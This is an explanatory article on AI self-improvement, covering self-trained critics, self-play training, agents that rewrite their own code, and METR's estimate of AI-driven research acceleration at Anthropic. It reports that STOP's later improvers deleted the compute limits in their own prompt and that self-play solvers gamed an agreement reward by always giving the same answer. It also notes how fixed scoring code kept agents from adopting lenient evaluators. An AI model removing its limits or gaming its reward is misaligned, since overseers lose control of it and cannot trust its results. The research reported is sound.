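A model that can't find the flaw in a solution can often find it when it also sees a correct solution, because it only has to compare the two. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) uses this to train a critic without human grades. A teacher copy of the model sees the problem, an attempted solution and a reference solution. A student copy, which becomes the critic, sees only the problem and the attempt. The student writes a critique, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. Training also rewards the student for correctly judging whether the attempt is right.

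The experiment tested the critic with Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems that the model solved less than 20% of the time, using up to 20 rounds of criticism and revision. Accuracy reached 27.4% with the trained critic and 20.6% with an untrained one. On problems the model had failed in all 32 attempts, accuracy with the trained critic reached 5.5%, about twice the untrained result. According to the paper's summary, the method roughly doubles accuracy on hard mathematics, but this is true only of the hardest group.

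The gains in science were larger. On the hardest questions, the small model's accuracy was 1.5% without a critic, 2.1% with an untrained critic and 21.0% with the trained one. Qwen3-235B, which is about 30 times larger, scored 8.0% without a critic. That comparison probably favours the small model, since its critic seems to have been trained on reference solutions from the same benchmark.

Training made the critic's approval more reliable. An untrained critic's scores rose from round to round while accuracy stayed flat. When the two critics accepted the same share of solutions, those the trained critic accepted were three to five times as likely to be right. Training also made the critic's comments more useful. Even when an answer key supplied the verdicts, the trained critic's comments raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points more than the untrained critic's did.

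Wu and Raghunathan then trained the model that writes the solutions, starting from a version that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. They continued its training inside the loop, where it revised its work in response to criticism, and based the reward on an answer key. For comparison, they repeated the training with the model as its own critic.

| How the model trained | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
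|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| In the loop, as its own critic | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| In the loop, with the trained critic | 31.2% | 43.3% |

First attempts improved even though the reward depended on the final revision, so the model kept some of what it learned from criticism. More steps of ordinary reinforcement learning brought no gain. But 6.1 points of the 7.5-point improvement in first attempts came without the specially trained critic.

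Reference solutions show the critic what it missed, so it no longer depends only on its own judgment. It can then find mistakes in similar problems whose solutions it hasn't seen. But this mostly moves the circularity to the training data, which must include correct solutions. Even the version without reference solutions needed correct final answers. Neither is available for problems that nobody has solved, so the method depends on how well the critic's skill transfers from easier ones. Wu and Raghunathan suggest repeating the process, with better models making subtler mistakes that train better critics, but they ran only one iteration.

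### Models that set their own problems

Self-play, the method behind AlphaZero, might also keep a language model supplied with problems that match its ability. In Zhao, Wu and colleagues' *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both sets programming problems and solves them. It writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The model then has to work out one missing piece: the output, an input that would produce it, or the program itself.

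The solver is rewarded only if running the Python code confirms its answer. The problem-setter's reward is 1 − p, where p is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, but it is zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails. For example, a problem that the solver gets right one time in eight earns the problem-setter 0.875.

After self-play, a coding version of Qwen2.5-7B improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of coding and mathematics tests. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although self-play had trained it only on code. The general version, which had no earlier post-training, rose from 39.8 to 46.8, about the same as the 46.7 scored by Qwen's own conventionally post-trained version. This is impressive for a method that uses no human-written problems, but it doesn't show that self-play can go beyond conventional methods.

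Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the outside check as well. They made two copies of a model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers each one ten times. The solver's most common answer becomes the official one, and training rewards the solver for matching it. If p is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the challenger earns

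1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|

minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree, which is meant to find questions at the edge of the solver's ability. The software keeps questions on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree.

The three models below improved early, then levelled off or declined. The scores are averages over several mathematics tests, and the last column gives the share of official answers that were right according to Gemini.

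| Round | 0.6B model | 1.7B model | 4B model | Right labels (4B model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16.8 | 32.7 | 42.6 | |
| 1 | 27.4 | 39.2 | 48.1 | 71.0% |
| 2 | 27.2 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 56.2% |
| 3 | 25.1 | 37.0 | 49.1 | 48.8% |
| 4 | 25.2 | 38.3 | 46.5 | 42.2% |

In a smaller sample that GPT-4o checked, the share of correct labels fell from 79% in round one to 63% in round three. The questions became harder, as intended. The round-one solver correctly answered 59% of the round-one questions but only 47% of the round-three questions.

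### When the solver is also the judge

R-Zero's labels got worse partly because the solver set them by voting on its own answers. If it misreads a question the same way most of the time, the resulting wrong answer becomes the label, and training makes the mistake more likely. The challenger's reward adds to the problem by favouring questions on which only half of the solver's ten answers agree. The label for such a question is less likely to be right than when nearly all ten agree.

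Results were worse when the challenger and solver shared weights, so that one model was used for both roles. The average score peaked at 47.3 in the first round and fell to 43.9 by the fourth. The labels were also less accurate in every round, with accuracy falling to 32.6% by the third. Huang, Yu and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions that come from its own biases.

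Wrong labels explain only part of the decline. The smallest model began to decline when about 70% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when 49% were. The researchers suggest that training only on self-generated material also reduced variety and amplified biases, as in model collapse. Chengsong Huang, one of the researchers, acknowledged to VentureBeat that falling label quality was a fundamental problem for this kind of training.

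### Why self-play collapses

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated two parts of a self-play system that usually change together, the reward and the filter that decides which problems enter the training data. The model, Qwen3-4B, wrote short programs and predicted their output. The filter ran each program twice and admitted it only if it worked and gave the same output both times. When predicting, the model earned its reward either for giving the correct output or for agreeing with its other answers.

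They repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language in which every valid program outputs exactly one whole number. The ranges below cover different rewards for the problem-setter.

| Solver's reward | Filter | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 14% | 53% |
| Correct output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | On | 67% | 60–63% |
| Correct output | Off | 0.2–0.6% | 50–58% |
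| Agreement | Off | 0.2–0.7% | 18–38% |

Even the agreement reward worked with the filter on, but without the filter the solver could earn the full reward by giving the same answer every time, right or wrong. Within about 200 training steps in Python, its answers agreed almost perfectly and were almost all wrong. Rewarding correct outputs didn't prevent collapse in Python, because the training data filled with programs whose output varied from run to run or depended on formatting details.

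Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward. In the tiny language, however, rewarding correct outputs prevented collapse without a filter, though it didn't produce much improvement. The filter is also an outside check. The agreement reward succeeded only on problems that Python had already shown to have a definite answer, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can do without outside facts.

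A more accurate reward for the problem-setter can speed up a collapse. When the solver was rewarded for agreeing with itself and the filter was off, the system collapsed faster if the setter's reward came from real outputs than if it came from the setter's own guesses. The researchers attribute this to the setter writing cleaner problems when its reward came from real outputs, which made it easier for the solver to learn to agree with itself.

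When the filter let through 5% of the programs it should have rejected, accuracy on new problems barely changed, but the gap between agreement and correctness in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy was still 65% when the filter let through 20% of these programs, but fell to 0.4% when it let through 40%. Even at 40%, the average over a wider set of tests stayed slightly above its starting level, so a developer watching only that average could have missed the collapse.

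### Running out of useful problems

A strict filter prevented collapse but didn't keep the model improving. In Pu and colleagues' experiment, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps and more slowly until about step 440, then stagnated. By then, fewer than 1% of the setter's proposed problems were entering the training data. Loosening the filter didn't help, because too few of the proposed problems were valid and at the right difficulty.

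A problem-setter can also earn reward for problems that differ only superficially. R-Zero's penalty compares the wording of questions within one batch, so it can miss a reworded idea or a question repeated from an earlier batch. Even so, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 3.3 points lower without the penalty. *R-Diverse* (2026) attributes the collapse of such systems to a "Diversity Illusion". It adds a penalty based on a memory of earlier problems and measures variety by the skills that problems require.

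Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that model-written problems can become uselessly complicated even with a perfect checker. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 3,323 theorems to prove in Lean. For each theorem it hadn't yet proved, a second copy of the model wrote an easier, related problem for practice. When the copy's reward depended only on the solver's success rate, more than 80% of its problems eventually had long conclusions that joined alternatives with "or". Lean could check the proofs, but practising on these problems didn't help with the original theorems.

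The remedy was a third copy of the model, called the guide, which scored each practice problem for relevance and clarity. With the guide, the system kept improving for 200 rounds, much longer than R-Zero did. It passed the estimated limit of ordinary reinforcement learning in fewer than 80 rounds, and its own limit, estimated from a fitted curve, was 7% higher. It also proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each.

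The comparison with the larger model is uneven because the smaller system generated about 6.3 million attempts, or roughly 1,900 per target theorem, counting attempts at practice problems. The scores also count theorems proved at any point during training, so they measure success on this set rather than on new theorems. Bailey and colleagues assumed an eventual plateau by fitting an S-shaped curve to the results, although the curve fits the data closely.

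Self-play can also run short of useful problems for a more general reason. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, point out that the setter, solver and judge all use the same weights. As with the data-processing inequality, no exchange among them can add facts about the world.

A setter can still write problems that it could not solve itself, for example by multiplying two large primes and asking for the factors. The solver can learn from such problems if they contain a pattern that is new to it but simple enough for it to find. Problems that are too hard look like noise to it. Liu, Qi and colleagues therefore argue that lasting progress requires a setter and judge that improve along with the solver, a model whose capacity grows, and a supply of outside information. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal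 Human Supervision* (2025) adds a small amount of outside information by showing R-Zero's challenger a few human-written examples and mixing human problems into the training data.

### How much human judgement remained

All these systems began with models that had learned from human writing, and people designed their training. Beyond that, they depended on people to different degrees:

| System | What judged the answers in training | Other human input |
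|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | A verifier trained on expert scores | Problems, scoring rules and expert grades for critiques |
| Self-Trained Verification | An answer key | Problems and reference solutions |
| Absolute Zero | Python | Types of task and rules for valid programs |
| R-Zero | A vote among the solver's answers | Instructions for the challenger and limits on difficulty |
| Self-guided self-play | Lean | Target theorems and criteria for a good practice problem |

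Training loops still depend on human judgement when people no longer run them day to day. DeepSeek's last two iterations used no human labels, but the verifier that replaced those labels had learned from experts. Bailey and colleagues developed the guide's criteria by repeatedly reading the generated problems, finding flaws and rewriting the guide's instructions. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a setter, a solver and a judge together and extends the method to tasks without checkable answers, but it still starts from predefined pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Chen and colleagues' survey found that fully closed loops are rare in every category, including systems that change their own standard of what counts as better.

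### Did the gains grow?

None of these experiments showed gains that kept growing from one iteration to the next. R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model gained 5.5 points in the first round, 0.4 in the second and 0.6 in the third, then lost 2.6 in the fourth. The rise from 0.4 to 0.6 is too small to mean much. Shao and colleagues evaluated only their final prover, so their results can't show whether DeepSeek's later iterations helped more than the earlier ones.

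Absolute Zero reports a more hopeful result, that larger models gained more from self-play. Its coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model levelled off, while the other two were still improving after 200 steps. If better models gain more from self-play, each round might prepare a model to gain more from the next. But a model that starts out larger differs from one that has improved through self-play, and in R-Zero's first round the smallest model gained the most.

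A better test is whether improving part of the system that trains the model, such as the problem-setter, makes later learning more effective. There is some evidence that it does. With the general version of Qwen2.5-7B, Absolute Zero scored 46.8 when it also rewarded the model for setting good problems, and 45.4 when it trained the model only to solve them. Training the problem-setter accounted for 1.4 of the 7.0 points gained. Bailey and colleagues also found that a trained problem-setter worked better than a frozen one, whose problems the solver soon mastered.

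These comparisons meet part of the standard for recursive self-improvement, because a component of the improver changed and the solver learned more as a result. They don't show that the advantage grew over successive generations. In their survey of agents, Liu and colleagues class both Absolute Zero and R-Zero as ways of training a model and treat recursive self-improvement as a separate category. Neither system changed the learning algorithm or reward formulas that its researchers had written.

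## Agents that rewrite their own instructions and code

Testing a new learning algorithm usually requires training a model. An agent's harness is much easier to change, because an agent that can program can edit it without changing the model's weights. Chen and colleagues call editing the harness the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. If the agent can also edit the code that proposes and tests changes, it can try to improve how it improves itself.

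### From proofs to tests

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he described in 2003, is the strictest version of this idea. The machine searches for proofs about its own code while it works, and it can rewrite even the proof search. Before any rewrite, it must prove that making the change now has higher expected utility than continuing as it is, including the chance of finding a better rewrite later. If the machine's assumptions about the world are right, it never accepts a change that helps now but does more harm later.

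Nobody knows how to produce such proofs for an agent built on a language model. In their paper on self-reference, Zhang and colleagues prove that no general procedure can decide whether a self-modification is an improvement. Even simple cases are hard to settle by reasoning. For example, a tool for running tests could help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how the model was trained. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody had found a feasible implementation until powerful language-model agents arrived.

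Working systems therefore make the change first and then test the new version on a benchmark. This is practical, but it gives up most of what the proof guaranteed, because a benchmark score depends partly on luck and covers only the tasks in the benchmark.

### An improver applied to itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built one of the first such systems with a language model. Their improver is a short program that takes a scoring function u, a solution s and a language model L, and returns a better solution:

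s′ = I(u, s, L)

The first improver asks the model for several better versions of s and returns the one with the highest score. Because the improver is itself a program, it can also be the thing to improve. Its score, û, is the average score of the solutions it produces on a set of tasks. Each round applies the current improver to its own code:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

This has the same form as Liu and colleagues' equation for recursion, with û providing the feedback.

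The main task was to work out a hidden rule about strings of ten bits from examples, some of them mislabeled. With GPT-4, the average score on new instances rose over the first few rounds of self-improvement, but with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open model, it fell. This recalls von Neumann's critical level of complication, but three models and one task are too few to establish that language models have such a threshold.

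Zelikman and colleagues then took an improver from a four-round GPT-4 run and applied it to five tasks it had not encountered:

| Task | Starting solution | With the first improver | With the improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String puzzle | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Logic problems (3-SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network (maxcut) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
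| Hidden rule, no wrong labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improved program was better on all five, so the improvement was not limited to the original task. But part of the gain may come from more computation. One of GPT-4's improvers searches over several rounds and builds on the three best solutions so far, whereas the first improver only requests a batch of candidates.

The table also measures how well the improver improves other programs. Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver can do this well without being good at improving itself, and that scores did not have to rise in every round. They state that STOP "is not full recursive self-improvement", because the language model never changes. They also had to protect the limits on computation, because later versions of the improver deleted these limits when they were in its own prompt.

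### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the idea to a complete coding agent. The system works as follows:

1. The software picks a parent from an archive of agents. An agent is more likely to be picked if it has a high score and few working children.
2. The parent reads the logs of its benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it.
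3. The resulting child attempts ten programming tasks, and then more if it does well.
4. The software adds the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve also build on an archive of programs, but they use a separate language model to write new ones, whereas here the programs in the archive write their own successors.

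The archive began with one simple agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had tools for running commands and editing files. After 80 rounds, the score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages.

The Polyglot figures cover the full benchmark. The best agent scored higher, 38.0%, on the 50 tasks that guided the search. This kind of gap is likely when a system picks the best of many agents on a small test, because some high scores are due to luck. The SWE-bench result is probably a little too high as well, because it comes from tasks that also helped select the winner.

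Many of the edits were practical. They let the agents view selected lines instead of whole files and replace a particular piece of text. The agents also added what was in effect a refinement loop to their own harness, in which they made several attempts at a task, took earlier attempts into account and had a model choose the best.

These changes also helped with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score.

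Two comparison runs each removed one part of the system to show what it contributed. In the first, the original agent made all the edits, so the agents it edited could change but the agent doing the editing could not. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. The second run had no archive, and each edit built on the latest working version, so one bad edit made later progress harder. The best agent in the full SWE-bench run had two ancestors that scored below their parents, and a system that kept only its top scorer would have discarded them.

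The run with the frozen improver is close to the test for compounding, and it suggests that the evolved agents were better at making edits than the original agent. But coding is an unusually favourable case, because editing an agent is a coding task. Getting better at writing poetry would not necessarily help an agent rewrite its own code. The experiment is also hard to repeat, since one SWE-bench run takes about two weeks and costs a lot in model calls.

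### Instructions that agents write for themselves

An agent can also change its harness by writing instructions for later use. A skill is a folder of such instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can open when it needs them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks from fields such as finance, science and software engineering. Skills from human experts raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations of model and harness improved. The typical benefit is probably smaller than 16.6 percentage points, because reviewers had rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

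Li and colleagues also tested three of the agents with skills that the model wrote itself. In one session, the model studied the task and wrote skills without solving it. In a second session, a fresh copy of the model attempted the task with those skills.

| Agent | No skills | Its own skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
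| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents did worse with their own skills than with none. In an earlier version of the benchmark, the skills had almost no effect. *SoK* (2026), an overview of research on skills, reports an average loss of 1.3 points for that version.

The larger losses are only partly due to bad advice. Li and colleagues read a small sample of the runs and found that Codex and Gemini usually did not open the skills. In some Claude Code runs, writing the skills interfered with solving the task. One skill presented a mistake about units as fact, which made an answer wrong by a factor of 1,000, but the benchmark's maintainers later changed that test to accept the same interpretation. The clearest success is also weak evidence, because the skill listed the exact items that the test would check.

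These models wrote their skills before anyone had attempted the task, so they had no feedback. *Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillPlumber, a system in which the agent tries the task first and a verifier marks the result. After a failure, a model labels each instruction by whether the agent followed it, which helps separate bad advice from good advice the agent ignored. The agent then revises the skill and tries again, stopping when it passes or after five rounds.

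| SkillsBench tasks solved (of 87) | No skill | First skill | First skill, any of five more attempts | Revised skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39 | 35 | 48 | 59 |
| Opus 4.8 | 32 | 34 | 44 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35 | 30 | 45 | 54 |

The revised skills beat having no skill by 22 to 25 percentage points, more than the average gain from human-written skills. But the comparison favours the revised skills, because the agents developed them on the same tasks with the verifier's help, and a task counted as a success if the agent passed it in any round. Extra attempts with the first skill account for at least half of the apparent gain from revision.

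The rest of the gain seems to be real. Tan and colleagues reran the 52 tasks that GPT-5.5 had failed with its first skills three times, without revising the skills further. GPT-5.5 solved an average of 22 tasks with the revised skills and 7 with the first ones. Its revised skills also helped the other two models, which solved 17 and 18 of these tasks, compared with 9 each with their own first skills.

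*SkillPlumber* also gives its improver a shared library of strategies for diagnosing failures and revising skills. The system adds to this library after every three tasks, so later revisions could benefit from earlier ones. Removing the library changed the number of repaired tasks by only one. The agents' skills improved, but their accumulated experience did little to make them better at revising skills.

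### A better agent or a better improver?

An agent's own benchmark score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (Wenyi Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore chooses parents by the combined success rate of an agent and all its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this as an approximation to the Gödel machine's ideal. The combined rate still doesn't separate an agent's skill at editing from its skill at tasks, since its descendants may do well because it is good at editing or because they inherited code that was already good.

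*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program with a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the program. The meta agent can also rewrite the procedure for deciding what to change next, which was fixed and hand-written in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Over 100 rounds, the system learned to predict which research papers a conference would accept and to design reward functions for training a simulated robot.

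The researchers then moved the results to a new job, grading solutions to olympiad problems. They froze each meta agent and gave it 50 rounds to improve a task agent. The score is the increase in grading accuracy on new problems, as a median of five runs:

| What came from the earlier runs | Gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| The task agent only | 10 points |
| The meta agent only | 62 points |
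| Both | 63 points |

The first and third rows use the same task agent and number of rounds, and differ only in the improver. This is almost exactly the comparison that the test for compounding requires, and the new improver did far better than the old one. It had built a record of past scores and a memory for its conclusions. In one entry, it noted that an edit had made the paper reviewer accept 94% of papers, and it planned a correction. Agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the same two earlier jobs gained nothing in this test.

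The 62-point gain overstates the new improver's ability to improve a grader. The task agent started at zero because its answers were not in the required format. Correcting that might have produced much of the gain, although the original meta agent usually failed to fix even the format in 50 rounds. The rounds may also have used different amounts of computation.

The difference was much smaller in a longer experiment, in which the meta agents could keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds. Systems that started with the earlier improvements reached 64.0% accuracy, and those that started from scratch reached 61.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier improvements helped at first, but the systems that started from scratch largely caught up. Building the better improver had also taken 100 rounds, so it might have to be reused on several jobs before it saved as much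 work as it took to build.

There may have been little room for a larger difference, since a human-designed grader scored 67.0% on the same test. A harder task might separate the two systems more clearly. These experiments show that one improver was better than its predecessor and that the advantage carried over to a new field, but not that the advantage grows over successive generations. *Hyperagents* does not claim to have established self-accelerating improvement.

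### Changing the evaluator as well

In *Hyperagents*, the tests that decide which agents are better stay fixed. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets part of that evaluation improve too. Its system divides the search into periods. Within each period, one evaluator judges all the agents while competing evaluators develop alongside them. At the end of the period, a competing evaluator replaces the current one only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as human-graded proofs. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator.

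Iacob and colleagues used this method to develop a coding agent together with a model that reviews its code. They compared it with a search that combined the Huxley-Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents* but kept its evaluation fixed. Both searches used GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. The scores below are for new tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software projects:

| Reasoning effort | Simple harness | Fixed evaluation | Evolving reviewer |
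|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The harness found by the search with an evolving reviewer scored 13.3 points higher than the simple harness at low reasoning effort, but only 2.7 points higher at high effort. Much of what the search found was therefore a substitute for longer thinking. The comparison also doesn't show how much the reviewer's improvement mattered, because the new system both added a reviewer and let it evolve.

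The method can also work where no automatic test exists. Iacob and colleagues used search to evolve a proof writer together with a grader, and the proof writer roughly matched Huang and Yang's hand-built olympiad pipeline. A panel of model graders gave them average scores of 4.03 and 4.08 out of 7, respectively. When the panel also included the evolved grader, the averages were 4.33 and 4.07.

A changing evaluator can also correct a bias that a fixed one would keep. In the fixed search, the reviewer model accepted machine-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected machine-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted, then rewarded its successors for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates but was less accurate overall than the one from the fixed search.

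The researchers chose that extra objective, supplied the examples with known answers, and wrote the rule for replacing evaluators. The agents could not edit the code that keeps score and runs the search. These fixed parts stop the system from adopting a more lenient evaluator. They also require someone to provide trustworthy examples in each new field before an evaluator can improve there.

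## What has been observed at AI companies

The agents in the previous section rewrote the code around models whose weights stayed fixed. At AI companies, agents also help build the next model, which is much closer to the machine Good described. But the evidence comes from ordinary work, where models, staff, hardware and methods all change at the same time, so it is easier to see that AI development has sped up than to work out why.

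### More code, and somewhat more research

In a 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code into shared projects per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The company's model, Claude, now writes most of that code.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to work out how much extra research this represents. Kwa (2026) used a standard economic formula:

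U = M^β

U is how many times more research each person produces, M is how many times more code they produce, and β is the share of working time spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is about 2.8. This assumes that AI speeds up only coding. The result barely depends on how far code can substitute for other kinds of work. If other work were a strict bottleneck, for example, researchers would spend the time they saved on that work, and their code output could at most double.

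Research also needs computing power. Kwa borrows a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, in which the pace of progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If an eightfold increase in code makes researchers 2.8 times as productive and their computing power doesn't change, the overall pace of progress rises by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8.

Even this estimate may be too high. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although that figure was very uncertain. If AI inflated Anthropic's line count to the same extent, useful output rose about 4.4-fold and research per person about twofold. Some of the new code may also have little value, since people use AI to write things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa still thinks research per person probably more than doubled, but others at METR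 disagree.

Staff give much larger numbers when asked how much AI helps them. In a March 2026 survey, the median answer at Anthropic was that AI had increased people's output fourfold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In METR's earlier trial, developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about 20%. They used older models, and some had little experience with them, so the trial doesn't suggest that AI slows people down now.

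Anthropic writes in its essay that people still choose research directions. It had similarly reported in April that the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". Chen and colleagues made roughly the same distinction between verifying results and deciding what deserves evaluation.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at the models themselves instead of the code. METR's staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from August to October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work. They did not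 try out the unreleased models, but they saw those models' scores and the dates when most employees gained access to them.

Those dates matter because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, or may never release it. A chart of public releases can therefore miss the models that companies are using to do the research.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025:

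| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The alternative analyses vary so much partly because an index like this has no natural unit. Whether a rise from 150 to 160 is as large as a rise from 140 to 150 depends on assumptions about how hard the underlying tasks are. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The confidence interval includes only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it doesn't account for this problem.

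Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. They would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. They based this conclusion on the index and other internal evidence. It is unknown how far it extends to open-ended work.

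METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace had exactly doubled, from 1.0 to 2.0, AI would have contributed 0.8 of the increase. The guess is subjective, and METR called it substantially uncertain. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

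Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reported that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would help separate AI's contribution from everything else. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and agreed with many of its conclusions. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

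The assessment is still much better evidence than a company's account of itself, because METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. It is fairly good evidence that the acceleration is real, but the size of the acceleration is less certain, and how much of it is due to AI is even less certain.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, that progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. That speed-up came almost entirely from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's models show a similar change about a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents weren't good enough at the time. Anthropic's may therefore be the same one-off gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, rather than a result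 of coding agents.

This would explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR's own explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist about the beginning of the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI mattered a great deal in late 2025, and that AI had probably become the main cause by October 2026. But if the pace doubled in late 2025 and then stayed level, the original cause must have faded about as fast as AI's help grew. That is possible, since gains from a new training method do run out. Or the pace may have kept rising, and the data are too noisy to show it.

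Karthik Tadepalli's explanation gives more of the credit to hardware. Training compute, which METR ruled out, is separate from the compute that researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become K times as productive has good reason to give them K times the compute for experiments. Under Greenblatt's rule, the pace then rises by

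K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

Labour accounts for 55% of that increase and compute for 45%. If METR's 80% covers both, the share due to AI's labour is 0.55 × 80%, or 44%.

Tadepalli infers the growth in experimental compute from what a rational company would do, and METR did not verify how Anthropic allocates its compute. If extra chips were scarce or expensive, Anthropic may have bought fewer, and AI would deserve more of the credit. There is also no single correct way to divide the credit when each input makes the other more useful. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. AI removed that delay, but the extra experiments still needed machines to run on, which a model can't provide by revising its own work.

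### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

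These figures come from models before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on that later stage, so the acceleration in OpenAI's record can't come directly from reasoning training.

The improvement in loss cannot come directly from self-critique either, because when researchers measure loss, the model only assigns probabilities to the next token of a fixed text and has no opportunity to draft, criticise or revise. Self-critique could have contributed only earlier, by helping agents write better training code or by improving the data the models learned from.

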